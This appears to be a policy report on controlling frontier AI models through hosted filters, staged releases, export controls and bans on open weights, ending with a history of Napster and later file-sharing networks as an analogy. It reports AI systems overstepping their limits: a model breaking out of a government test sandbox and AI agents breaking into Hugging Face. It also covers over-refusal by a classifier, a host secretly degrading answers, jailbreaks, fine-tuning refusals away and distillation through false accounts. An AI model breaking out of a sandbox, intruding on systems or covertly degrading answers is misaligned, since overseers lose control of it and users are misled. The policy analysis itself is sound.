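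After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique and is little guide to how well the classifier would block others. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 users get a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Every customer received the change without installing anything, and none could keep the old version.

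The improvement made the model less useful for some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about this and about blocked questions on basic biology. A host that wants to show the authorities that it is careful has a reason to tolerate such complaints, because officials are more likely to notice a dangerous answer than many needless refusals.

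A host can also change a model without telling anyone. When Fable 5 first came out, Anthropic secretly made it give worse answers to questions about building advanced language models. According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Anthropic did this by altering both the user's prompt and the model's answer. It soon stopped after widespread criticism. Deliberately giving customers worse answers without telling them is worse than openly refusing, because they may act on the bad advice they paid for.

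### Letting a few customers in first

Hosting also lets a developer release a model gradually. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected government and technology partners so that they could find and repair weaknesses in critical systems. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it then served one underlying model to two groups under different rules.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6 in June, but at the government's request. It gave vetted partners access to the model and postponed the public launch until July. Mayer Brown, which describes the release without naming the company, reports that the developer told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that he didn't think the process was optimal.

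This kind of release gives defenders a head start, and the developer can stop at any stage if something goes wrong. But its protection depends on the partners' own security, because an intruder can exploit the staff or passwords of any organisation on the list. Just Security cites reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. The head start also helps little unless the partners use the time to repair the flaws they find.

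An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which American developers could give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the scheme. After what happened in June, developers have good reason to treat the scheme as compulsory.

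### What gets past the host

A provider that bans an account doesn't necessarily stop the person behind it. Anthropic says that others used 24,000 false accounts to copy Claude's capabilities. A provider that looks only for accounts with unusually heavy use could easily miss such an operation. A million requests divided evenly among 24,000 accounts come to about 42 each, which is fewer than many ordinary users send in a week. To find the connection, the provider has to compare accounts, looking for shared payment details or similar prompts.

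Closing the accounts also doesn't stop the copier from training a new model on the answers it already has. If that model's weights become public, the original developer can't control who runs it.

Other misuse is discovered only after the damage, because a pattern has to form before anyone can recognise it. The espionage campaign had already used Claude by the time Anthropic banned the accounts. Someone who needs a single harmful answer may leave no pattern, in which case the only real obstacle is the filter that checks the request as it arrives.

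No filter is reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to bypasses. It distinguishes narrow bypasses, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. Nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5 by the end of June, but the company expects that someone eventually will. It aims to make bypasses difficult and to detect them quickly.

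It therefore matters how serious a bypass must be before a government may withdraw a model. Anthropic argued that if any narrow bypass were enough, no developer could release a model. It has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposed criteria are how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. But all four companies sell or host models, so a government might reasonably want someone else to do the scoring.

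### Who should hold the power?

Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before Lutnick's letter, proposed a law that would let the American government stop or discourage the release of any model with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same case in an essay.

The law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for biological and cyber risks, loss of control over the model, and the automation of AI research. An independent evaluator would review the results, and fines would rise with repeated violations.

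Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance. The thresholds weaken that accusation because they would burden Anthropic and exempt most start-ups. But a start-up that grew past them would lose its exemption, and a later government could lower them. OpenAI's plan is weaker because its evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

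After the June order, Anthropic objected to the procedure but still supported blocking powers. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Hyperdimensional compares the order with drug regulation. When the American drug regulator rejects a drug, it has to rely on grounds set out in law, explain itself in writing and allow an appeal, and Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

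Members of Congress from both parties had similar concerns. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four of them put twelve questions to Lutnick. They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation that the 2018 act requires, what evidence it had, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies.

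Kessler replied to such criticism that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that licences do, and that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more security. Acting before an appeal would make sense if a bypass really did let strangers attack power stations. But officials acting that quickly are more likely to misjudge a technical report, and in June the company had no formal way to correct them. A law could allow an emergency suspension and require a reasoned review within days.

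Others object to concentrated power, whoever holds it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access, whether through a company's filters or export controls, leaves control with a few powerful firms and reduces competition and individual agency. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. A European hospital that had built Fable 5 into its work, for example, would have lost it on a Friday night because of a dispute it had no part in.

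Congress has also considered a power aimed more at the models than at their users. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order leading developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop, which published a piece opposing it. Lieu was also one of the four who questioned the June order. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want the government to have such a power and still want Congress to define it.

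### Regulating the data centres

In November 2026, the United States extended export controls to companies that rent out computing power. The rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a licence when certain advanced chips will give a company based in China, Macau or another listed country remote use of computing power above a set limit. It covers data centres worldwide and can apply to chips they already have. Suppliers must ask what checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers and who owns them, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

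WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. BIS reversed that position publicly and invited comments for 60 days, but it also kept the power to impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly.

The November rule is easier to obey than the June order. A data centre has far fewer customers renting hundreds of chips than Anthropic has users, and it can check who owns a company before signing a contract. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for customers in the listed countries. Companies already renting out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

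The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. This is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model on rented machines, but much less of an obstacle to running one whose weights are already public. The SGLang team served DeepSeek's model to thousands of users on 96 H100s, about an eighth of the limit.

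## How much control is left once a model's weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the powers that Anthropic used on Fable 5. It can't recall the model, install a better filter on every copy or see what people ask. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get past the safeguards built into the weights, either by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means wording a prompt so that the model ignores its rules. Any remaining control over the model's use belongs mainly to the companies that host it and the governments that regulate them. The few laboratories able to publish a better model can also decide to keep its weights private.

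### From LLaMA to Kimi K3

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the files only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, someone posted a public download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people who already had the files kept them and passed them on. In March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop.

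After LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta could still enforce its licence, which forbade commercial use. A company selling a product based on the leaked files would have risked a lawsuit, but anonymous hobbyists had little to fear. The leak is good evidence of how quickly a developer loses control of a file, even one it never meant to publish. LLaMA was weaker than the best closed models of its day, so we can't infer much from the leak about how much harm follows.

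Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA. It is still easy to copy, because the file is roughly 1.6 terabytes and takes less than four hours to download over a connection of one gigabit a second. Running it is harder, because it needs 16 or more data-centre chips.

Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that K3 broke out of the test environment of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model didn't try to break into other companies' websites, but the researchers said the test showed that it lacked cybersecurity controls. Moonshot later scaled down the offensive cyber abilities of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

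Unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, Moonshot can't make everyone adopt the change. It can move customers of its own service to K3.1 Pro, but anyone with a copy of K3 can keep using it. Most people will probably switch to newer models anyway, but those most likely to keep K3 for its offensive abilities are the people the change was meant to restrain.

### Hosts as a chokepoint

K3 is so expensive to run that most of its users will probably reach it through a host, which can refuse customers, keep records or stop offering the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that don't work and recognise that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control when they publish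 a model's weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Hosts have little commercial reason to restrict access to a model, because a host that questions its customers may lose them to one of the many others that offer the same model. A government can remove this disadvantage among domestic hosts by requiring every one of them to question customers, but customers can still turn to hosts abroad, including the developer's own service in China.

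The United States has more influence over foreign companies than most governments do. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". It also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sanctions on Moonshot would probably deter large companies and any foreign host that needs American customers or banks. They would have less effect on a small host that needs neither, because it can run the published weights without dealing with Moonshot.

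Making hosts liable for serving Chinese models would also be a poorly targeted way to prevent misuse. A host could be penalised when its customers use DeepSeek to summarise invoices, but not when they use an American open-weight model to plan a burglary. A duty to check large or suspicious customers, whichever model they use, would address misuse more directly.

A determined user can avoid inference providers by renting chips. Sixteen H100s are enough to hold DeepSeek-V3, and at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, they cost $32 an hour, or about $8,400 for eleven days. A rental of that size is far below the American limit on remote computing.

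### An attack with DeepSeek's model

In October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike found that a group it calls Vapor Panda was using DeepSeek's model in a hacking campaign against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. Over 11 days, CrowdStrike saw attacks on targets in at least 14 countries, including 19 organisations in the United States. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes these findings.

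iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity by the intruders inside nine organisations, so most of the 200 may have come to little harm. The hackers used an open-source program that lets a language model operate other software. They ran it mainly on DeepSeek's model, together with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person directed the work in Mandarin.

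It is unclear from these accounts whether the group used DeepSeek's own service, another host or machines it controlled. DeepSeek or another host could have closed the group's account if it had noticed the attack, but nobody could have shut off a private copy that way. Even if a host had closed the account, the group could easily have moved to another, because the program works with any service that uses the same interface as OpenAI's.

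A host might well have noticed the program's traffic. Its planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion, by CrowdStrike's count. That is a lot for one customer, about 0.2% of the input DeepSeek's servers processed on the day in February 2025 for which it published figures. An attacker could make the traffic harder to spot by dividing it among many accounts or hosts. The cost would not deter anyone, since that many input tokens cost about $210 at DeepSeek's price of 15 cents per million.

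The hackers may not have needed an open-weight model. The program's documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 used Claude. An open-weight model's advantage to an attacker is that no single company can end the work by closing an account.

The program itself has been just as hard to recall. Its author withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, according to researchers at Google, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

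### How long does a restriction on a closed model matter?

Restricting a closed model is most effective while people can't get an equally good model elsewhere. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones overall. According to the Manhattan Institute, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, such as finding software flaws and breaking into web applications. That gap was six to ten months in 2025.

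Suppose a government bars the public from a closed model on the day of its release, and an open-weight model of similar ability comes out four months later. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the open-weight model, so the restriction no longer keeps that ability from them. If officials act only after the closed model has been on sale for three months, the restriction works for only one month.

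If the institute's range applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026, an open-weight model of equal ability would have arrived between August and November. This is a projection from an average, and a particular skill may take longer to match. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test without making it equally good at real work.

The lag is also longer for people with less equipment. It is four months for those who can pay for a host or a rack of chips. For a single gaming card, Epoch earlier estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months. A restriction on a closed model can therefore keep an ability from amateurs for months after well-funded groups have it.

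The length of the lag may depend partly on access to closed models. If Chinese developers learn a great deal from the answers of American models, blocking their access would lengthen the lag. The Manhattan Institute reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3. But Fable 5 was available for only a few days in June and part of July before K3 came out. Moonshot had probably done most of K3's training before it could use Fable 5, so Fable's contribution was probably limited to improving a nearly finished model.

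An essay in Lawfare argues that the United States cannot stay ahead by denying rivals its best models. The shrinking lag supports that view, at least if staying ahead means leading by years. But a delay of a few months can give defenders a useful head start. If developers hold back each new model in the same way, the public stays a few months behind, even though each restriction soon loses its effect.

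Whether a four-month head start is long enough depends on how fast people install fixes. A software company may fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but a hospital running old equipment may take a year to apply the fix, so the head start is little help to the hospital.

These estimates hold only if someone keeps publishing strong models. If every leading open-weight developer stopped, the existing models would remain available but fall further behind as closed models improved. A four-month lag would grow to about 16 months after a year.

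### Who can stop the supply?

Few laboratories publish the weights of models close to the frontier, and the most prominent are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The Manhattan Institute notes that in almost every month of 2026, the largest Chinese open release had more weights than the largest American one. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government can certainly stop its companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

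Webster lists several benefits that could explain why. Open releases put Chinese technology into use around the world, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and challenge the high prices of American developers. Chinese companies also have too few chips to serve all their users while training new models, so it helps them if other companies do some of the serving.

He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown. Anyone trying to reach many people online in China already faces identity checks and surveillance, whichever model they use to write the message. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, who similarly predicted in July that China might conclude, as the United States had, that some models were too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

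On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the thresholds. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights, if any one of these conditions held:

- the developer trained the model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
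- the model has at least two trillion weights;
- the model ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The ministries would also ban some exports outright, including AI tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it meets the second condition, but it may not meet the first. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion. The size condition therefore covers large mixture-of-experts models that a limit on training effort could miss.

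Whether a developer needs a licence also depends on how it offers the model abroad. As the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), using an API gives a foreign customer answers, but not the weights or the ability to run the model independently. A customer who receives the weights can run the model independently, even if the Chinese developer keeps the intellectual property.

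| How the developer offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or hosted software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Controlled, with a licence required |
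| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The Chinese draft would make hosted access the easiest way to sell a restricted model abroad. The United States took the opposite view in June, when Lutnick's order treated foreigners' use of Claude as needing an export licence. Foreign customers who used a hosted Chinese model would depend on a company that could later refuse them service, much as Fable 5's users depended on Anthropic.

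China's draft export controls are lenient towards open releases. The commerce ministry says exports under an automatic licence can go ahead once registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that the proposal would not automatically require people to stop using Chinese models they have already downloaded. But Shivam also reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute finds it unclear how the automatic licence would work in practice, and thinks the paperwork could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

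One part of the announcement took effect immediately and requires exporters, until the final rules apply, to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad. On 22 October, a social media account of China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed the report in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an interest in choosing reassuring examples, but two completed releases are some evidence that officials weren't using registration to block them.

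In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could shut off the supply, even though it isn't doing so now. An automatic licence fits that interpretation because once developers have to file before publishing, officials could start examining the filings and delay a release that worried them.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the rules as a proposal.

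### What Chinese developers now hold back

Some Chinese developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. They present both decisions as following the government's proposal. That may be right, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to withhold the weights, because customers who can't download a model have to buy access to it.

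Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level that could do actual harm. A developer worried about this can either keep the weights private, as Alibaba did, or weaken the dangerous abilities before publishing. Keeping the weights private lets it correct mistakes later. Changes made before publication affect every copy of that version, but the developer can't correct those copies if it missed something.

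Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though no current method removes the risk completely. Leaving it out should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because fine-tuning can remove refusals while leaving the knowledge intact, but an attacker has to teach the model any skill it never learned. However, a model that can't recognise how a program might be attacked is also less help to someone trying to secure it.

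Export controls would do nothing about misuse inside China. If Vapor Panda's operators work there, they could use a restricted model without exporting it.

Developers outside China could replace some of the Chinese supply of open models. In March 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a coalition with Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab and others to build open frontier models. Shivam points out that Nvidia has a commercial interest in this because wider use of open models can increase demand for its chips. A government that wanted to end the supply of open models would therefore have to deal with companies in several countries.

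### The American dispute

In the summer of 2026, some officials in the Trump administration suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open-weight models through export controls and other measures. Tech Policy Press reported that the restrictions would be retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia and Microsoft had business reasons to sign, since Nvidia sells the chips that hosts use and Microsoft hosts open-weight models.

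The public also has an interest in keeping open models available. Hugging Face's staff needed one to investigate the attack on their systems, and Truth on the Market argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. An essay in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model and will build on open ones instead. It adds that if the United States shut down its open-weight development, these groups would turn to Chinese models and China's progress would probably not slow.

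Supporters of restrictions can cite tests of how easily people can misuse the Chinese models. In 2025, the American government's testing centre found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures matter most for hosted copies, because someone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, and stronger refusals only make them take more work to remove.

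Anthropic has called for targeted controls. One way to target them is through the law it proposed in June, which would let the government block a dangerous release. For an open-weight model, the government would have to use that power before publication. But the law would do little to stop Moonshot or DeepSeek, which could publish in China regardless of what an American evaluator decided.

Tech Policy Press takes a position between the two camps. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says the industry campaign went too far, because the case against a ban doesn't justify exempting open models from rules to reduce risk. It proposes requiring every model developer to reduce likely and foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This position is more persuasive, because a developer of open weights has only one opportunity to make its model safe, which is a reason to do more testing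 before release.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain to increase the supply of American open-weight models. Leading developers want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This could draw users away from Chinese models, but developers couldn't recall any model once they had released it.

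### Could a ban work?

Lawyers disagree about what a restriction on open weights could achieve. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whether the ban covers publishing, hosting or possessing weights.

A ban on American companies publishing new weights would be fairly easy to enforce, because few companies can train advanced models, and those that can are well known and have a lot to lose. But Chinese open models would still be available. A ban on hosting those would stop most American businesses from using them, because most businesses buy from established providers and won't break the law to save money on tokens. It would do little to stop a criminal from renting 16 chips and running a Chinese model privately.

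A ban on possession would be the hardest to enforce. Officials would have to find files on private computers and servers, where users can rename, compress or encrypt them. K3 is conspicuous when it runs because it needs so many chips, but a small model can run on a gaming card without drawing attention.

A more basic problem with export controls on published weights, according to another essay in Just Security, is that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would destroy open access. The essay argues that this would probably stifle American innovation without doing much about foreign risks, and would do little about misuse at home. It recommends judging models one at a time. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed some closed weights under export control but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

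Any such judgement has to come before the first download and cover developers in more than one country. The Chinese draft and Anthropic's proposed law would each let a government act at that stage, though neither would bind the other country's companies. In a statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), China's commerce ministry said in October that it supported dialogue with other countries about the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. It also promised automatic licences for open-source releases.

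## Why did shutting down Napster not stop file sharing?

Record companies lost control of their songs in a similar way 25 years earlier. In June 1999, Shawn Fanning and Sean Parker released Napster, a free program that let people copy music from one another's computers. A lawsuit took it offline in July 2001. By August, according to one estimate, people were copying more files through other programs than they ever had through Napster. They could keep sharing because the lawsuit had only shut down Napster's list of songs, and the songs themselves were still on millions of hard disks.

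### An index without any songs

Anyone with a computer could turn a compact disc into MP3 files small enough to send over the internet. Finding a stranger who was online and had a particular song was harder. The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) describes how Napster solved this. When a user logged on, the program sent the names of that person's MP3 files to Napster's servers, which added them to a shared index. Other users could search the index for a song or an artist. The server returned the matching file names and, once a user chose one, the internet address of the computer that had the file. The file went directly from one computer to the other, so the music never passed through Napster's servers.

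This arrangement was cheap to run because users supplied the storage and most of the bandwidth. It also spread quickly. Pew Research Center's *The Music Downloading Deluge* (2001) reported that 29% of adult internet users in the United States had downloaded music by February 2001, up from 22% the previous summer. Napster had 26.4 million users in 14 countries that month, according to ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps*.

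### How the index became the target

The record companies sued Napster in December 1999. Napster's users copied the songs, so the companies had to show that Napster was responsible for the copying. They argued that it was liable for contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping others to infringe, and for vicarious infringement, which means profiting from infringement that one has the right and ability to stop.

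The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely agreed with the record companies in February 2001. It ruled that Napster was not liable merely because people could use file sharing to break the law. But the industry had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and Napster could search its index and close any user's account. The judges treated the index as premises that Napster had a duty to police.

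Under the order that followed, the record companies had to name their songs and give examples of the file names, and Napster had to block them. But users chose the file names, and they could get a song past the filter with a slight misspelling that other users would still recognise. At the beginning of July 2001, Napster switched off transfers to install a filter that analysed the sound itself. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ordered it to keep them off until the filter worked well enough, telling the company that the standard was "to get it down to zero". The Ninth Circuit suspended this second order in mid-July while it considered the case, but Napster never reopened the free service. The court upheld the order the following year in *A&M Records v. Napster* (Beezer, 2002).

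Controlling the index worked very well as a way of stopping Napster. Filtering had driven many people away even before the shutdown. ClickZ reports that between February and June 2001, the number of home users fell by 31% and the total time they spent on Napster fell by 65%, so the average user went from about four hours a month to two.

Hilary Rosen, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), didn't expect shutting down Napster to stop file sharing. Napster's brief, which the digital-rights group EFF published, quotes her as saying she had no illusions about putting file copying "back in the box", whatever the outcome of the lawsuit.

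### Where the users went

According to Adweek, the research company Webnoize estimated that users of four other systems downloaded more than 3 billion files in August 2001. Napster's best month had been February, with about 2.8 billion. More than a billion of the August downloads were on one network, FastTrack, according to the Dallas Observer's *Industrial Evolution*. By October, FastTrack had reached 1.81 billion and typically had 1.3 million people connected at once, compared with 1.57 million for Napster at its peak, according to HITS Daily Double's *Use of Napster Alternatives Increases Again*.

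These are one company's estimates, and the later figures include video and other media as well as songs, but they are good evidence that the shutdown moved file sharing elsewhere instead of ending it. The record companies had also given people few reasons to stop. Their subscription services, MusicNet and Pressplay, did not open until December 2001 and tightly limited what subscribers could do with the music.

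The simplest replacement for Napster was a copy of its design. Programmers had worked out how Napster's servers communicated with users' computers and released free server software called OpenNap, which anyone could run. But each OpenNap server kept a central index, so its operator could be sued as Napster had been, and use soon declined. The systems that lasted either distributed the index or did without one.

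### Networks without a central index

Gnutella, which came out in March 2000, had no index. *Mapping the Gnutella Network*, by Ripeanu, Foster and Iamnitchi, reports that each computer stayed connected to an average of 3.4 others. A search went to these neighbours, which checked their own files and passed the search to their neighbours. A counter usually stopped the message after seven steps. Any computer with a match sent a reply back along the same path, and the searcher then downloaded the file directly from it. Seven steps covered most of the network, because over 95% of pairs of computers were at most seven steps apart.

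This was an inefficient way to search because Gnutella had to send each request to almost every computer on the network, while Napster could look in one place. Ripeanu and colleagues estimated that a network of 50,000 computers would generate about 330 terabytes of messages a month, excluding file transfers. That was about 1.7% of the traffic on the main American internet links in December 2000. Gnutella still grew from 2,063 computers in November 2000 to 48,195 in May 2001.

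Gnutella did have a small central element. To join, a new user needed the address of at least one computer already on the network, and a few well-known sites supplied these addresses. Closing those sites would have inconvenienced new users, but they could still have joined using the address of any connected computer.

Kazaa, the most popular program on the FastTrack network, was a compromise between Napster's efficiency and Gnutella's resilience. Liang, Kumar and Ross (2004), in *The KaZaA Overlay*, studied the network by connecting their own computers to it. The software made some users' machines, generally those with fast connections, into "supernodes". Each supernode indexed the files of the ordinary users connected to it, as Napster's servers had done for everyone, and could pass searches on to other supernodes. In these tests, a supernode usually had between about 55 and 160 ordinary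 users connected to it.

More than 3 million people used the network on a typical day, and Liang and colleagues estimated that it had 25,000 to 40,000 supernodes. To close the index, a court would have had to find tens of thousands of privately owned computers faster than the software could promote new ones. Each user's program also stored the addresses of up to 200 supernodes, so it could connect to another when one disappeared. Such switching was already routine, since connections between supernodes lasted only 11 minutes on average.

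The companies behind these programs still had some power. Morpheus shared the FastTrack network with its rival Kazaa until 2002, when a dispute with the network's owners cut its users off. It moved to Gnutella, and The Austin Chronicle's *Current File Sharing Services* called it a shell of its former self. But Kazaa's distributor couldn't keep its users on the official program. Liang and colleagues found that many had switched to an unofficial copy called Kazaa Lite.

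BitTorrent was created to reduce the cost of distributing large files. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) explains that a website offering a popular file normally pays for every download. BitTorrent splits the file into pieces, and the people downloading it upload the pieces they already have to one another, so the number of computers supplying a file grows with demand for it. Each user's program favours those who upload to it in return, which discourages people from downloading without uploading.

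At first, BitTorrent users needed a server called a tracker to find one another, and websites offered the small "torrent" files that described each download. The trackers and websites were obvious targets. TorrentSpy, which listed more than a million torrents, closed in 2008 after film studios sued it. But from 2005, BitTorrent programs could divide the tracker's list of downloaders among users' own computers, with each storing a small part. The Pirate Bay, the best-known torrent site, closed its tracker in 2009 because users no longer needed it.

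People still needed somewhere to search, but a search site had become very easy to copy. Police seized the Pirate Bay's servers in 2006, and the site was back within days. In 2012, someone compressed the codes for about 1.6 million of its torrents into a 90-megabyte file, roughly the size of one music album.

### Suing the makers of the software

Decentralisation was also a legal defence. The Ninth Circuit had held Napster responsible partly because it could police its index, which gave other developers a reason to build systems they couldn't police. This worked for a while. According to the Congressional Research Service, copyright owners had won nearly all their cases against file-sharing companies until they sued Grokster and StreamCast, the distributor of Morpheus. Two courts found them not liable for their then-current software, because neither company saw or controlled what users copied.

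The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result in June 2005, based on the companies' intent. Under its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, anyone who distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. There was plenty of evidence of this intent. In advertisements it had prepared, StreamCast asked what people would do when the courts shut Napster down, and an internal email described a plan to capture Napster's 32 million users. StreamCast's chief technology officer wrote that the goal was to get sued because it was the best way to get into the news.

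Grokster closed that November. But people had already downloaded well over 100 million copies of the two companies' software, and those copies didn't depend on a company server to find files. Under the ruling, a developer could also distribute the same technology with much less legal risk by not encouraging infringement, in advertising or otherwise.

Closing a popular program could still reduce file sharing. In October 2010, a court ordered the company behind LimeWire, then the leading Gnutella program, to disable the software. The market research company NPD found that 9% of American internet users got music through file-sharing programs in the last quarter of that year, down from 16% three years earlier. Part of the fall must have come before the order, and some LimeWire users switched to other programs. The share of file sharers using FrostWire, a program based on LimeWire's code, rose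 from 10% to 21% in one quarter.

### Suing the users and blocking the sites

In September 2003, the RIAA began suing individuals, starting with 261. By December 2008, when it announced the end of the campaign, it had taken action against about 35,000 people. If 10 million Americans were sharing files, the average file sharer had about a one in 1,500 chance of being caught in a given year.

The lawsuits seemed to frighten people at first. In Pew surveys, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. Some had probably stopped, while others had become less willing to admit downloading. BigChampagne, a company that monitored the networks, counted about 4 million people connected at once in September 2003 and about 9 million two years later. Its figures were worldwide, so they included many people the RIAA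 could not sue.

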